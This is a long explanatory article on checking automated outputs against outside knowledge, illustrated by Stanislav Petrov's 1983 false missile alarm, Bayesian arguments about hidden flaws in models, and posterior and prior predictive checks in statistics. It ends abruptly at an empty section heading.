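# Out-of-model plausibility checks in human and automated oversight

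## What is an out-of-model plausibility check?

An out-of-model plausibility check is a test of whether an automated system's output makes sense, based on knowledge the system did not use. The name is descriptive, not an established technical term, but people often have to decide whether to believe a machine's confident answer. In the best-known case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false.

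The *system* is the automated device, statistical procedure or AI that produces the output. Its *model* is the set of assumptions from which it computes that output. In 1983, one of these was, in effect, that a bright infrared source over an American missile field was rocket exhaust. The *overseer* is whoever can accept, question or reject the output, whether a person or another AI. A system can apply its model correctly and still be badly wrong, because the calculation does not test those assumptions.

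### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig gives the fullest account of the alarm in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The early-warning system, Oko, was a group of satellites that watched US missile fields from high, elongated orbits. The Soviet military had formally accepted it for service only in December 1982. At the Serpukhov-15 command centre, south of Moscow, a computer processed the satellites' data and automatically produced an assessment, though operators could also look at the sensors' picture.

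Shortly after midnight the algorithm registered a launch. A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon counted five missiles, and the message changed from a launch to a missile strike. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to Podvig. The visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov then told the command centre above his own that he considered the alarm false.

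Nobody in the bunker knew what had gone wrong. A commission reportedly found afterwards that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the geometry and offers a detailed explanation that is partly a guess. The designers had chosen a grazing view past the edge of the earth so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight before it reached the sensors. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun could line up. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, would then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer counted more launches.

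On this account, the model did not allow for clouds that behave like mirrors, though nothing had broken in the ordinary sense. This is an example of *misspecification*, in which a model's assumptions leave out or misdescribe how the data arise.

### Petrov's reasons

In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons for his disbelief, and they are of quite different kinds.

One concerned the attack itself. "Five missiles wouldn't wipe us out," Petrov told Anastasiya Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, and he pointed out that the United States had a thousand ready to fire. His training had taught him to expect hundreds, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Firing only five would have left nearly the whole Soviet arsenal intact and invited retaliation. Podvig, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's work, adds that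 Petrov thought an attack out of the blue unlikely even in that tense autumn. This is a pure plausibility check because it requires no knowledge of satellites. The same objection would have applied if a spy had reported the five missiles.

Another reason was the satellites' poor record. Oko was still in its early stages of operation, and false alarms were known to happen. Petrov also told the BBC that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking, and that he doubted this one could have done so. The strength of the signal made him suspicious. These are doubts about reliability, because distrust of a new system applies to whatever it reports and would have counted against a warning of a thousand missiles as well as a warning of five.

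Petrov also had no confirmation from ground radar, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, according to the Associated Press interview in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015). A radar reading would have been independent evidence, since it comes from a separate instrument observing the same event. Its absence, however, was weak evidence against an attack, because the radars could see warheads only once they had risen above the horizon. Forden and his co-authors put the warning time from radar at up to 15 minutes, against perhaps 30 from the satellites, so even in a real attack the radar screens would have stayed empty for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided after about five minutes, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), which was too early for radar to show whether any missiles were flying.

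The visual picture was probably better evidence, because it could show missiles before they crossed the horizon. However, accounts conflict on whether other readings supported the warning. GBH reports that Petrov checked other satellites and that their readings seemed to confirm the strike. In the BBC interview, he said that a group of "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles, but it is unclear which instrument they were reading.

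Petrov sometimes mentioned a further motive. He told GBH in 2016 that he had resolved not to be the cause of a third world war, though a year earlier he had told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts: "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." Reluctance to start a war is relevant to deciding how to respond to an alarm, but it is not evidence about whether missiles are in the air.

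We probably can't know how much each consideration influenced Petrov that night. The interviews date from two or three decades later, and he described the decision as more gut feeling than logic and put his confidence at only 50-50. The case therefore clearly illustrates a plausibility argument, but it is weak evidence that such an argument determined his decision.

### What is disputed

In popular versions of the story, Petrov keeps the alarm to himself. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, a short entry by an American nuclear-security organisation, says he decided not to report it. The BBC article opens the same way but later says that he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. The later passage is much better supported. Lebedev quotes General Yuri Votintsev, the commander who first heard Petrov's story,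 as recalling that Petrov informed all the command posts "literally within a minute" that the launch information was false. Silence would have achieved little anyway, because the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. Petrov's superiors therefore had both the alarm and his assessment of it.

A larger dispute is over what the Soviet leadership would have done with a confirmed warning. Many retellings assume a policy of launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. The BBC describes retaliation as the protocol. Lebedev goes further, describing a "START" button and a counter-strike that the computers would carry out without human interference.

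Podvig rejects this account. He writes that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose instead to ride out an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. An alarm could at most have led the leadership to issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have required positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from the radars. He and Podvig differ on what the confirmation would have been, but both say at least one more barrier stood between Petrov's bunker and a launch. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

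Podvig concedes that there is almost no documentary record and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. His account is still the most detailed, and it makes the "man who saved the world" version hard to defend. He thinks someone would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. That affects how much depended on Petrov's judgement, but not the reasoning behind it.

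### Three defining features

The check draws on knowledge that the system did not use. Oko's computer worked from infrared signals and had no information about what an American war plan would try to achieve. As it detected more missiles, its warning changed from a launch to a missile strike, but Petrov still thought five missiles were absurdly few for an attack. Which knowledge counts as outside the model depends on the system. If Oko's programmers had included a rule that treated very small attacks as suspect, applying that rule would not have been an out-of-model check, because it would have been part of the model.

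In this check, the overseer also judges the scenario as a whole. None of the five detections was strange on its own, so an overseer who examined them one at a time might have accepted them all. But for the output to be true, the United States would have had to decide to start a nuclear war with just five missiles, which would have been strange.

The same test works on reports from people. In January 1995 the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had intercepted a missile detected by early-warning radars. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Podvig observes that this detail should have raised immediate doubts about the report. The agency withdrew the story about an hour later. But scientists had launched a real rocket from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. An overseer who rejects a scenario as a whole may still need to find out which parts are true.

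Finally, the check can justify rejecting an output before anyone has found the fault. Petrov gave his verdict within minutes, but the explanation involving sunlight came only with later investigation. Podvig describes a mid-1970s incident in which a technical malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. One centre obeyed, but the others recognised the order as an error and ignored it. They are very unlikely to have traced the malfunction first.

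This freedom carries a risk, because the overseer's picture of the world may be mistaken. When Petrov made his decision, he could not be certain that the missile count would stop at five. A small strike was also conceivable. Soviet planners worried about an attack on their leadership and command posts, and they built backup command centres to survive one. Petrov's argument gave him good grounds to doubt the warning, but it could not prove that no missiles were coming.

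### How it differs from other tests

A confidence score is the most familiar guide to whether an output deserves trust, but that night it was misleading. Such a score expresses *in-model uncertainty*, which is calculated as if the system's assumptions were true. If the model treats every bright source over a missile field as a rocket, a very bright cloud produces a high-confidence alarm. A low score can still be a reason for caution, but a high score does not protect against errors caused by a false assumption.

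A search for faulty components checks whether the equipment is working as its designers intended. Petrov's crew made such a search and found nothing, but a false alarm can also occur when nothing is broken. Podvig's account includes an example from January 1978. During a visit by a senior party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The command centre of the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. Every component could have passed inspection, since the computer was processing the training data correctly.

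Consulting a second sensor brings in new data about the same event and is often the better remedy when one is available. After 1983, Forden and his co-authors report, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite in a different type of orbit to watching the same missile fields, so that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. But a second sensor must exist, have had time to detect something, and not share the first one's error. In 1983 the radars had not had time, and if GBH's account is accurate, the other satellites may have shared the error. A plausibility check needs only what the overseer already knows, so it is quick but can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

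### Errors, monitors and overrides

A *false alarm* is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a *miss* is the absence of a warning when something is. An overseer who rejects an output to avoid one of these errors risks making the other. Petrov's telephone call cancelled a false alarm, but the same call during a real attack would have turned a correct warning into a miss. Which error is more likely depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs, before considering the evidence in a particular case. The United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. When an event is rare enough, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good.

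The overseer can also be a *monitor*, an automated system that watches another system and raises warnings. Oko watched missile fields, so it was a system that needed oversight rather than a monitor. A program that read Oko's output and flagged a five-missile attack as implausible would have been a monitor.

An *override* is an overseer's decision to act against a system's output. It is separate from the check, which is only a judgement, so an overseer who finds a scenario absurd may still wait or ask for another reading. Petrov told the BBC that protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts, and that the operators who saw no missiles were only a support service. He went against the readouts, though he later said the odds that the alarm was real were even. He believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have passed the alarm on as genuine.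 That would have been a case of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong.

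## When is it rational to reject a confident output without finding the fault?

Petrov called the satellites' warning false without knowing what was wrong with them. For that to be more than a lucky guess, an overseer needs to weigh an output against the chance that an unidentified error caused it. Probability theory provides a way to do this and can justify disbelieving a very confident output, but how strongly depends heavily on how likely the event was beforehand. It does not determine what the overseer should do next.

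### The chance that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists who wrote it could have made a mistake, so their figure is really the probability of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

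P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The scientists supply only P(X|A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and suppose that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The last term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the scientists' own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation by far would be a flaw in the argument.

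The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. The flaw can lie in the background theory, in the assumptions used to apply it, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

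Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to an election forecast. A forecaster's model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. But Alexander points out that programmers write bugs that ruin the result, or staffers publish the candidates' chances the wrong way round, more often than once in a billion times. So the confidence stated within an argument can be far higher than anyone's confidence that the argument is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance the forecast is worthless, and that without it the race is 50–50. The incumbent's chance drops to 99.5%, and the challenger's rises from one in a billion to one in 200.

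One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the forecast too low. Alexander answers that the forecast is a reason to move away from the prior belief, here 50%, so any weakness in the forecast should move belief back toward 50%. This doesn't apply when the extreme figure is itself the prior. For example, Bob's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players is one in a billion, even if someone has rigged the draw, because there is no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

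At 99.5%, though, a sensible person still expects the incumbent to win. The general possibility of error rules out extreme confidence in an output, but it is seldom enough to reject the output. For that, the overseer needs a further reason, such as a low base rate or a sign of error in the output itself, and Petrov had both.

### Petrov's alarm in numbers

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose the odds of an American attack that night, before any alarm, were 1 to 100,000, and that a real attack would set off the alarm 99 times in 100. The designers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on a given night, but there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that something they did not foresee, such as sunlit clouds, will set it off. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore about one in a thousand, which makes the alarm about 990 times more likely during an attack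 than without one (0.99 divided by roughly 0.001).

Multiplying the prior odds by that ratio, as Bayes's rule for revising probabilities requires, gives odds of about 1 to 101, or a probability of attack of about 1%. An overseer who had trusted the designers' figure of one in a million would have used a ratio of 990,000 and arrived at 91%. Most of the disbelief therefore comes from allowing for faults that nobody has identified.

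Next comes the number of missiles. Suppose that half of all false alarms would show a salvo of only five, but just one real attack in a hundred would. Such a salvo is then 50 times likelier in a false alarm, so the odds of attack fall by a factor of 50 and the probability drops to about 0.02%. The calculation can be repeated for a severe crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 100:

| Prior odds of attack | Probability after the alarm | Probability after counting five missiles |
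|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 | about 1% | about 0.02% |
| 1 to 100 | about 91% | about 17% |

The system and the evidence are the same in both rows. In the first, the base rate alone makes the alarm very probably false, so an overseer who had never thought about American strategy would have been right to doubt it. In the second, the overseer should believe the alarm until they see the missile count, and then think it probably false. With these figures, the scenario check moves the probability of attack from above one half to below it only if the prior odds are between about 1 to 990 and 1 to 20. The autumn of 1983 was tense, so it isn't obvious what the prior odds were then.

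The check also doesn't cancel the alarm. Even 0.02% is about 20 times the probability before the siren went off.

The 50 is the least well-supported number, because nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks from which to estimate how often they begin with five missiles. An overseer who took the possibility of a small strike on command posts seriously might estimate that one attack in ten begins this way. The factor is then 5 and the probability of attack in the crisis case is 66%, so the check no longer justifies disbelief.

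The ratio also distinguishes an implausible output from a merely improbable one. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a million-ticket lottery, that number had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, yet readers rightly believe the report. A misprint could have produced any of the other numbers, so it was very unlikely to produce that one. Five missiles were suspicious because a fault could easily produce a report of such a small attack, while an American war plan probably wouldn't call for one.

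### Turning an argument round

The overseer's reasoning also has a purely logical form, which philosophers know from G. E. Moore's reply to the sceptic. In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lycan gives the example of an idealist who offers a valid argument that time is unreal, from which it follows that Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. Validity means only that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Lycan writes that a valid argument is at best an invitation to compare plausibility. Anyone who is surer that Moore had breakfast before lunch than that the premises are all true can therefore reverse the argument and conclude that at least one premise is false, without having to say which one.

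Petrov's objection has the same form. If an overseer is more confident that the United States would not attack with only five missiles than that all the premises behind the alarm are true, they can conclude that at least one premise is false without knowing about the clouds.

But Moore's reply is weaker against a satellite warning than against the sceptic. Lycan says that it works against bare philosophical premises, and that common sense must yield to evidence, as it did over whether the earth moves. An infrared reading is evidence. And "the United States would not attack with five missiles" is a judgement about another government's intentions, which is far less secure than Moore's memory of breakfast. Susanna Rinard disputes even the original version in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, challenging the idea that common-sense propositions are always more plausible than philosophical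 ones. The form of the argument still carries over to oversight, but its strength in a given case depends on how secure the background judgement is compared with the evidence against it, which the odds calculation is meant to estimate.

### Evidence against the claim and against the source

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a conclusion. In an example from his *Defeasible Reasoning*, sightings of many white swans suggest that all swans are white, but then an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all of them are. His report is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the earlier conclusion false. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an *undercutting defeater*. It removes the support that Herbert's report provided, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may still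 be right by accident. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives a perceptual example. A red light shining on an object is a reason to stop trusting its red appearance, but no reason to think it is some other colour.

Petrov's point about five missiles rebuts the warning, while Oko's history of false alarms undercuts it. An undercutting reason returns the overseer to whatever was credible before the output arrived, so its effect depends on the base rate. If a forecast of a close election turns out to be worthless, the overseer still doesn't know who will win. But when an alarm about a very rare event is worthless, the event almost certainly isn't happening, so the practical effect is much the same as a rebuttal.

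A rebutting reason can also become evidence against the source, because a source that reports something incredible has probably gone wrong. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analyses an example in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). In a published experiment on extrasensory perception, Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100. Chance would give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. If luck and telepathy are the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy is 0.999..., with more than a hundred nines.

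Jaynes was not persuaded, because there were other explanations. Someone might have kept careless records, left out her bad days, played a trick with a small mirror or invented the whole thing. He called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Any of them could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, and he thought each was more likely than telepathy before seeing the data. The data rule out luck, and the remaining probability is divided between telepathy and deception in proportion to their prior probabilities.

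Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion. If his prior for deception were one in a thousand (an invented figure), deception would be ten million times as probable as telepathy after a report of a spectacular score. The probability of telepathy would rise to about one in ten million, but more reports of this kind couldn't raise it further, because even higher scores would be just as easy to fake.

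In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), Jaynes argues that advocates of telepathy would have to bring the total probability of deception below that of telepathy before readers would believe in it. A true report can fail this demanding standard, as reports of meteorites once did, but the standard can be met. At the start of the chapter, Jaynes refuses to set the prior for telepathy at zero, because then no amount of evidence could change it.

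People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims that were either expected, such as that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, or surprising, such as that valium is. Some participants heard the claim from a clinical nurse specialist and others from a drug addict. People lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim, and gave a claim less weight when they trusted its source less.

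One of the Bayesian models Collins and colleagues tested, from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, treats an unreliable source as something like a coin flip. Suppose a source is 90% likely to be reliable and a claim is 1% likely to be true (both figures are invented). After the source makes the claim, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 16%, while the probability that the source is reliable falls to about 15%. An overseer can therefore treat an output as both some evidence for what it reports and strong evidence that the system is faulty.

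### When nobody knows P(X|not A)

If a missile alarm's sensors are responding to something other than an attack, an attack is about as likely as it was before the siren, so P(X|not A) is roughly the base rate. There is no such base rate for the case Ord and colleagues examine at length, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the earth.

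The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had replied with a layered argument. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Stable ones would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous in a collider yet harmless when cosmic rays create them, and losing charge quickly seems incompatible with not evaporating. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer matters only if the previous one fails, so together they make P(not A) much smaller than any single argument could.

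Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk. When an estimate is that low, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the experiment is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They admit that we have very little idea what that chance is, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the final word. This is a fair reason to ask for more analysis, but it is weak evidence of danger. Even if the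 safety argument is flawed, its conclusion may be true, since a black hole would still have to form, survive and grow fast enough to matter.

In an earlier dispute, over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, an influential safety analysis put the risk from one feared process, the conversion of the earth into "strange matter", below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the earth's survival, which is poor evidence of safety because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. When they corrected for this, they got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger.

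### Doubting only unwelcome results

Any output could rest on a hidden flaw, so an overseer can always find grounds for doubt, and will be tempted to look for them mainly when the output is unwelcome. Ord and colleagues similarly note that people who build risk models are liable to reach the answer they want, whether they are advocates hoping to find a project safe or protesters hoping to find it dangerous.

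In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that people reasoning in good faith can move further apart on the same evidence simply because they began with different views of how reliable its sources were. This can happen even when their prior opinions on the question don't distort how they process the evidence. Two overseers who disagree about a sensor's quality could also move further apart on the same readings, even if both update correctly.

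Judging a source by whether its claims are expected can also fail because the expectations may be wrong. Merdes and colleagues simulated this strategy in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* and found that it helps only if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) compared it with judging sources by how their claims turn out, and identified conditions in which no strategy works. A plausibility check based on badly mistaken beliefs about the world will reject good outputs, which will lead the overseer to distrust a good system.

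A partial remedy is to estimate the base rate and the chance of a hidden fault before seeing the output, and to use the same estimates whatever it shows. An officer who allows for unforeseen faults when the screen shows missiles should also allow for them when it is blank. The argument for discounting could itself be wrong, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, but when the original figure is very extreme, their method can matter even if it is probably wrong. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and a one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the remaining 10% still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

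### Disbelieving an output and declining to act on it

Pollock separates reasoning about what to believe from reasoning about what to do, and a lottery shows why. A one-dollar ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. It will almost certainly lose, but its average return is a thousand dollars, so it is well worth buying. Pollock concludes that the holder should believe only that the ticket is very unlikely to win. Someone who believed outright that it would lose would have no reason to buy it, however large the prize.

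The same applies to an overseer who disbelieves a warning. If they treat "implausible" as "false", they leave the remaining 0.02% chance that the warning is true out of every later decision, although it may matter a great deal.

Acting on a warning is worthwhile when the probability that it is true, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a true warning, exceeds the probability that it is false, multiplied by the harm of acting on a false one. Suppose that ignoring a real attack would be 10,000 times as bad as making a needless request for another sensor reading. The request is then justified at any probability above about 0.01%, so even the ordinary-night figure of 0.02% is enough. Launching missiles in response to a false alarm, however, would start a nuclear war. If that is at least as bad as failing to answer a real attack, retaliation requires a probability of at least one half. The 17% in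 the crisis case falls well short of that, though it would still be ample reason to wake people up.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for a general principle that the larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which a warning should be taken seriously. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching, but NASA dismissed their warning. They had no large statistical trials to support them, but NASA had to decide before any could be run, and risk managers often have to rely on rough expert judgement.

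This principle might let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough catastrophe, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses this worry for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but that doesn't help with warnings that are extremely unlikely to be true. Ord and colleagues give a more general reply. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A missile warning is different because everyone knows how a missile attack would do harm, and no comparable risk offsets it.

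## How do statisticians test a model that cannot doubt itself?

In the worked example of Petrov's alarm, most of the disbelief came from a one-in-a-thousand allowance for unforeseen faults, and no part of the satellite system could have supplied that figure. Statisticians have the same difficulty with the models they fit to data. A standard Bayesian calculation shows which of a model's hypotheses the data best support, but it assumes that one of them is true. To check whether even the best-supported hypothesis describes the data well, statisticians simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar.

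### The Bayesian principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone hires an agent whose interests differ from their own and whose work they can't fully monitor. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a statistical version. The principal is a statistician who writes a list of hypotheses. The agent, which is fictional though software now approximates it, starts with that list and a *prior* probability for each hypothesis. It learns only by using Bayes's rule to turn these into *posterior* probabilities as data arrive.

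The agent's prior probabilities add up to one, so it is certain that some hypothesis on the list is exactly true, but the statistician is not. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen a model whose maker could believe it included every systematic influence in the correct form, and that no model in social science comes close.

Suppose the agent is studying a coin and considers only two hypotheses, which it initially thinks are equally likely: the coin lands heads 50% of the time, or 90% of the time. The coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the agent's odds are about 1,260 to 1 that the coin is fair, a probability of 99.9%. Yet a fair coin would give 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 runs of 100 tosses. The 99.9% doesn't reflect this poor fit, because Bayes's rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the 90% hypothesis fits even worse.

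More data make the agent surer. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds for the fair coin are about 10<sup>31</sup> to 1. Gelman and Shalizi give the general result. Let d(θ) measure how much worse hypothesis θ predicts each observation, on average, than the true process does (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and let d* be the smallest such shortfall on the list. After n observations, the posterior probability of θ is roughly proportional to

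p(θ) exp{−n(d(θ) − d*)}

where p(θ) is its prior probability. Every hypothesis except the closest therefore loses probability exponentially. For the coin, the shortfall is about 0.08 per toss for the fair hypothesis and 0.15 for the other, and the difference builds up with each toss.

The hypothesis closest to the truth may still give a badly wrong value for the quantity the scientist cares about, and for some purposes it may not even give the best predictions. If two hypotheses are equally close, the posterior can swing between them forever. The agent has no reason to expect any of this, because it is certain that the truth is on its list, and a theorem of Joseph Doob guarantees, under fairly general conditions, that Bayesian updating will then converge on the truth.

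### Why "none of the above" is not a simple repair

One remedy is to add the hypothesis that all the others are false, but to update its probability, the agent has to know how likely the data would be if they were all false.

In the coin example, suppose the agent gives "none of the above" a prior of 1%. If this means that the coin has some other bias, with every value equally likely, its posterior probability after 70 heads is about 90%. If it means that a conjuror is choosing how each toss lands, the posterior depends on a theory of how conjurors choose. If it means "anything I haven't thought of", nobody can say how likely 70 heads would be. Gelman and Shalizi point out that even if someone could calculate this likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

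Ord and colleagues found the same gap in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, where nobody knew the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed. Jaynes could compare telepathy with deception because he had a fair idea of what deceivers would report. An alternative that definite is just another hypothesis on the list, and the list may still not include the true explanation.

### A posterior predictive check, step by step

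Gelman and Shalizi's answer is for the principal to inspect the agent's work. In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst first fits the model to the observed data y, which gives a posterior distribution for its parameters (the numbers it leaves open, such as a coin's bias). The analyst draws parameter values from that distribution, uses them to simulate a new dataset y<sup>rep</sup> of the same size as the real one, and repeats this thousands of times. Next comes the choice of a *test statistic* T, a feature of the data such as its maximum. The proportion of simulated datasets in which T is larger than in the real one estimates

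Pr(T(y<sup>rep</sup>) > T(y) | y)

which statisticians call a posterior predictive p-value. If it is very close to 0 or 1, the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect. The analyst then revises the model and starts again.

Suppose a machine's log covers ten days, with no faults on nine of them and 20 on the other. The analyst uses a Poisson model, the usual choice for counts of independent events that occur at a steady rate. For simplicity, the analyst fixes the rate at the observed average of two faults a day. Ties are common with counts, so the probabilities below are for a value at least as large as the real one.

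| Test statistic | Real data | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean faults per day | 2 | about 0.5 |
| Days without a fault | 9 | about 1 in 7.5 million |
| Most faults in one day | 20 | less than 1 in a trillion |

The mean looks ordinary because the analyst chose the rate to match it, but the maximum is almost impossible under the model. Although fixing the rate at 2 somewhat exaggerates how unlikely it is, the probability of such a maximum is still below one in a billion if the analyst starts from a flat prior and lets the rate vary over its posterior distribution.

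Outside knowledge comes in when the analyst chooses T. After that, the calculation takes place entirely inside the model, and a computer can do it with no knowledge of machines. Nothing in the Poisson model suggests checking the maximum, and an analyst who checked only the mean would have passed the model. An engineer who knows that one power cut can trigger twenty alarms would think of the maximum at once.

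The failed check does not show why the log doesn't fit the model. The true rate might vary from day to day, or a single event might have caused all 20 faults. A technician might also be entering ten days' faults in one sitting, in which case the log is misleading and the machine may be behaving as the model assumes. Each explanation calls for a different revision, and choosing among them requires more information about the machine or the technician.

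### Checks in practice

Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer graphs to p-values because a graph can show how a model is wrong. One of their examples is a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. The usual model assumes that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount, so a plot of bias before and after an election should show two parallel lines, one for states that redrew their districts and one for states that did not. When the researchers plotted their data, the line was much steeper for the states that had not redistricted. They rejected the model before they had a replacement, then fitted a new one that allowed different slopes. This changed their conclusion, because the new model showed that redistricting mainly brought partisan bias closer to zero rather than helping either party.

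A second example is closer to Petrov's reasoning. The researchers had estimated how people of different incomes voted in each state in the 2008 presidential election. In New York, voters in the second-lowest income group seemed to support John McCain far more than the groups just above and below. Gelman and Shalizi thought this possible but suspicious. The raw survey showed the same oddity, so comparing the model with the data couldn't settle the question, and they suggest looking at other surveys. Their doubt about the output came from knowledge about voters that was outside the model, whereas a posterior predictive check tests only whether the model could have produced the data.

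Both kinds of check are meant to show whether a model is wrong in a way that affects the conclusions. Gelman and Shalizi already assume that the model is false, and with enough data an analyst could reject any model in social science. Passing a check is therefore informative only if the check would probably have caught the error in question, a requirement that the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. The mean of the fault counts is not a severe test of the Poisson model, because almost any data would pass.

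Gelman (2024), in *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics*, argues that it is good that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers, because they alert the analyst to a problem with the model. He would rather have methods "fail loudly than fail quietly". This works only if someone looks at the answer and knows enough to find it ridiculous.

### Prior predictive checks

An analyst can also simulate data using parameter values drawn from the prior. This *prior predictive check* shows what the model implies about the world before it is fitted to real data.

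Suppose the analyst of the fault log is cautious about committing to a rate, and so gives its logarithm a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. About one in six machines simulated from this prior has more than 22,000 faults a day. Anyone who has worked with the real machine could reject that figure without reading the log.

The statistician George Box proposed a formal version in 1980, in which the analyst compares the real data with these simulations. This avoids judging the model against data that have already shaped it, but the result depends heavily on the prior. With the very wide prior above, about 40% of simulated logs would have a maximum of 20 or more, so the real maximum would raise no concern. The posterior predictive check does flag that maximum, because fitting has narrowed the rate to around 2. But it would probably miss the absurd prior, which ten days of data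 are enough to override, so an analyst has good reason to run both checks.

### Can the check itself be Bayesian?

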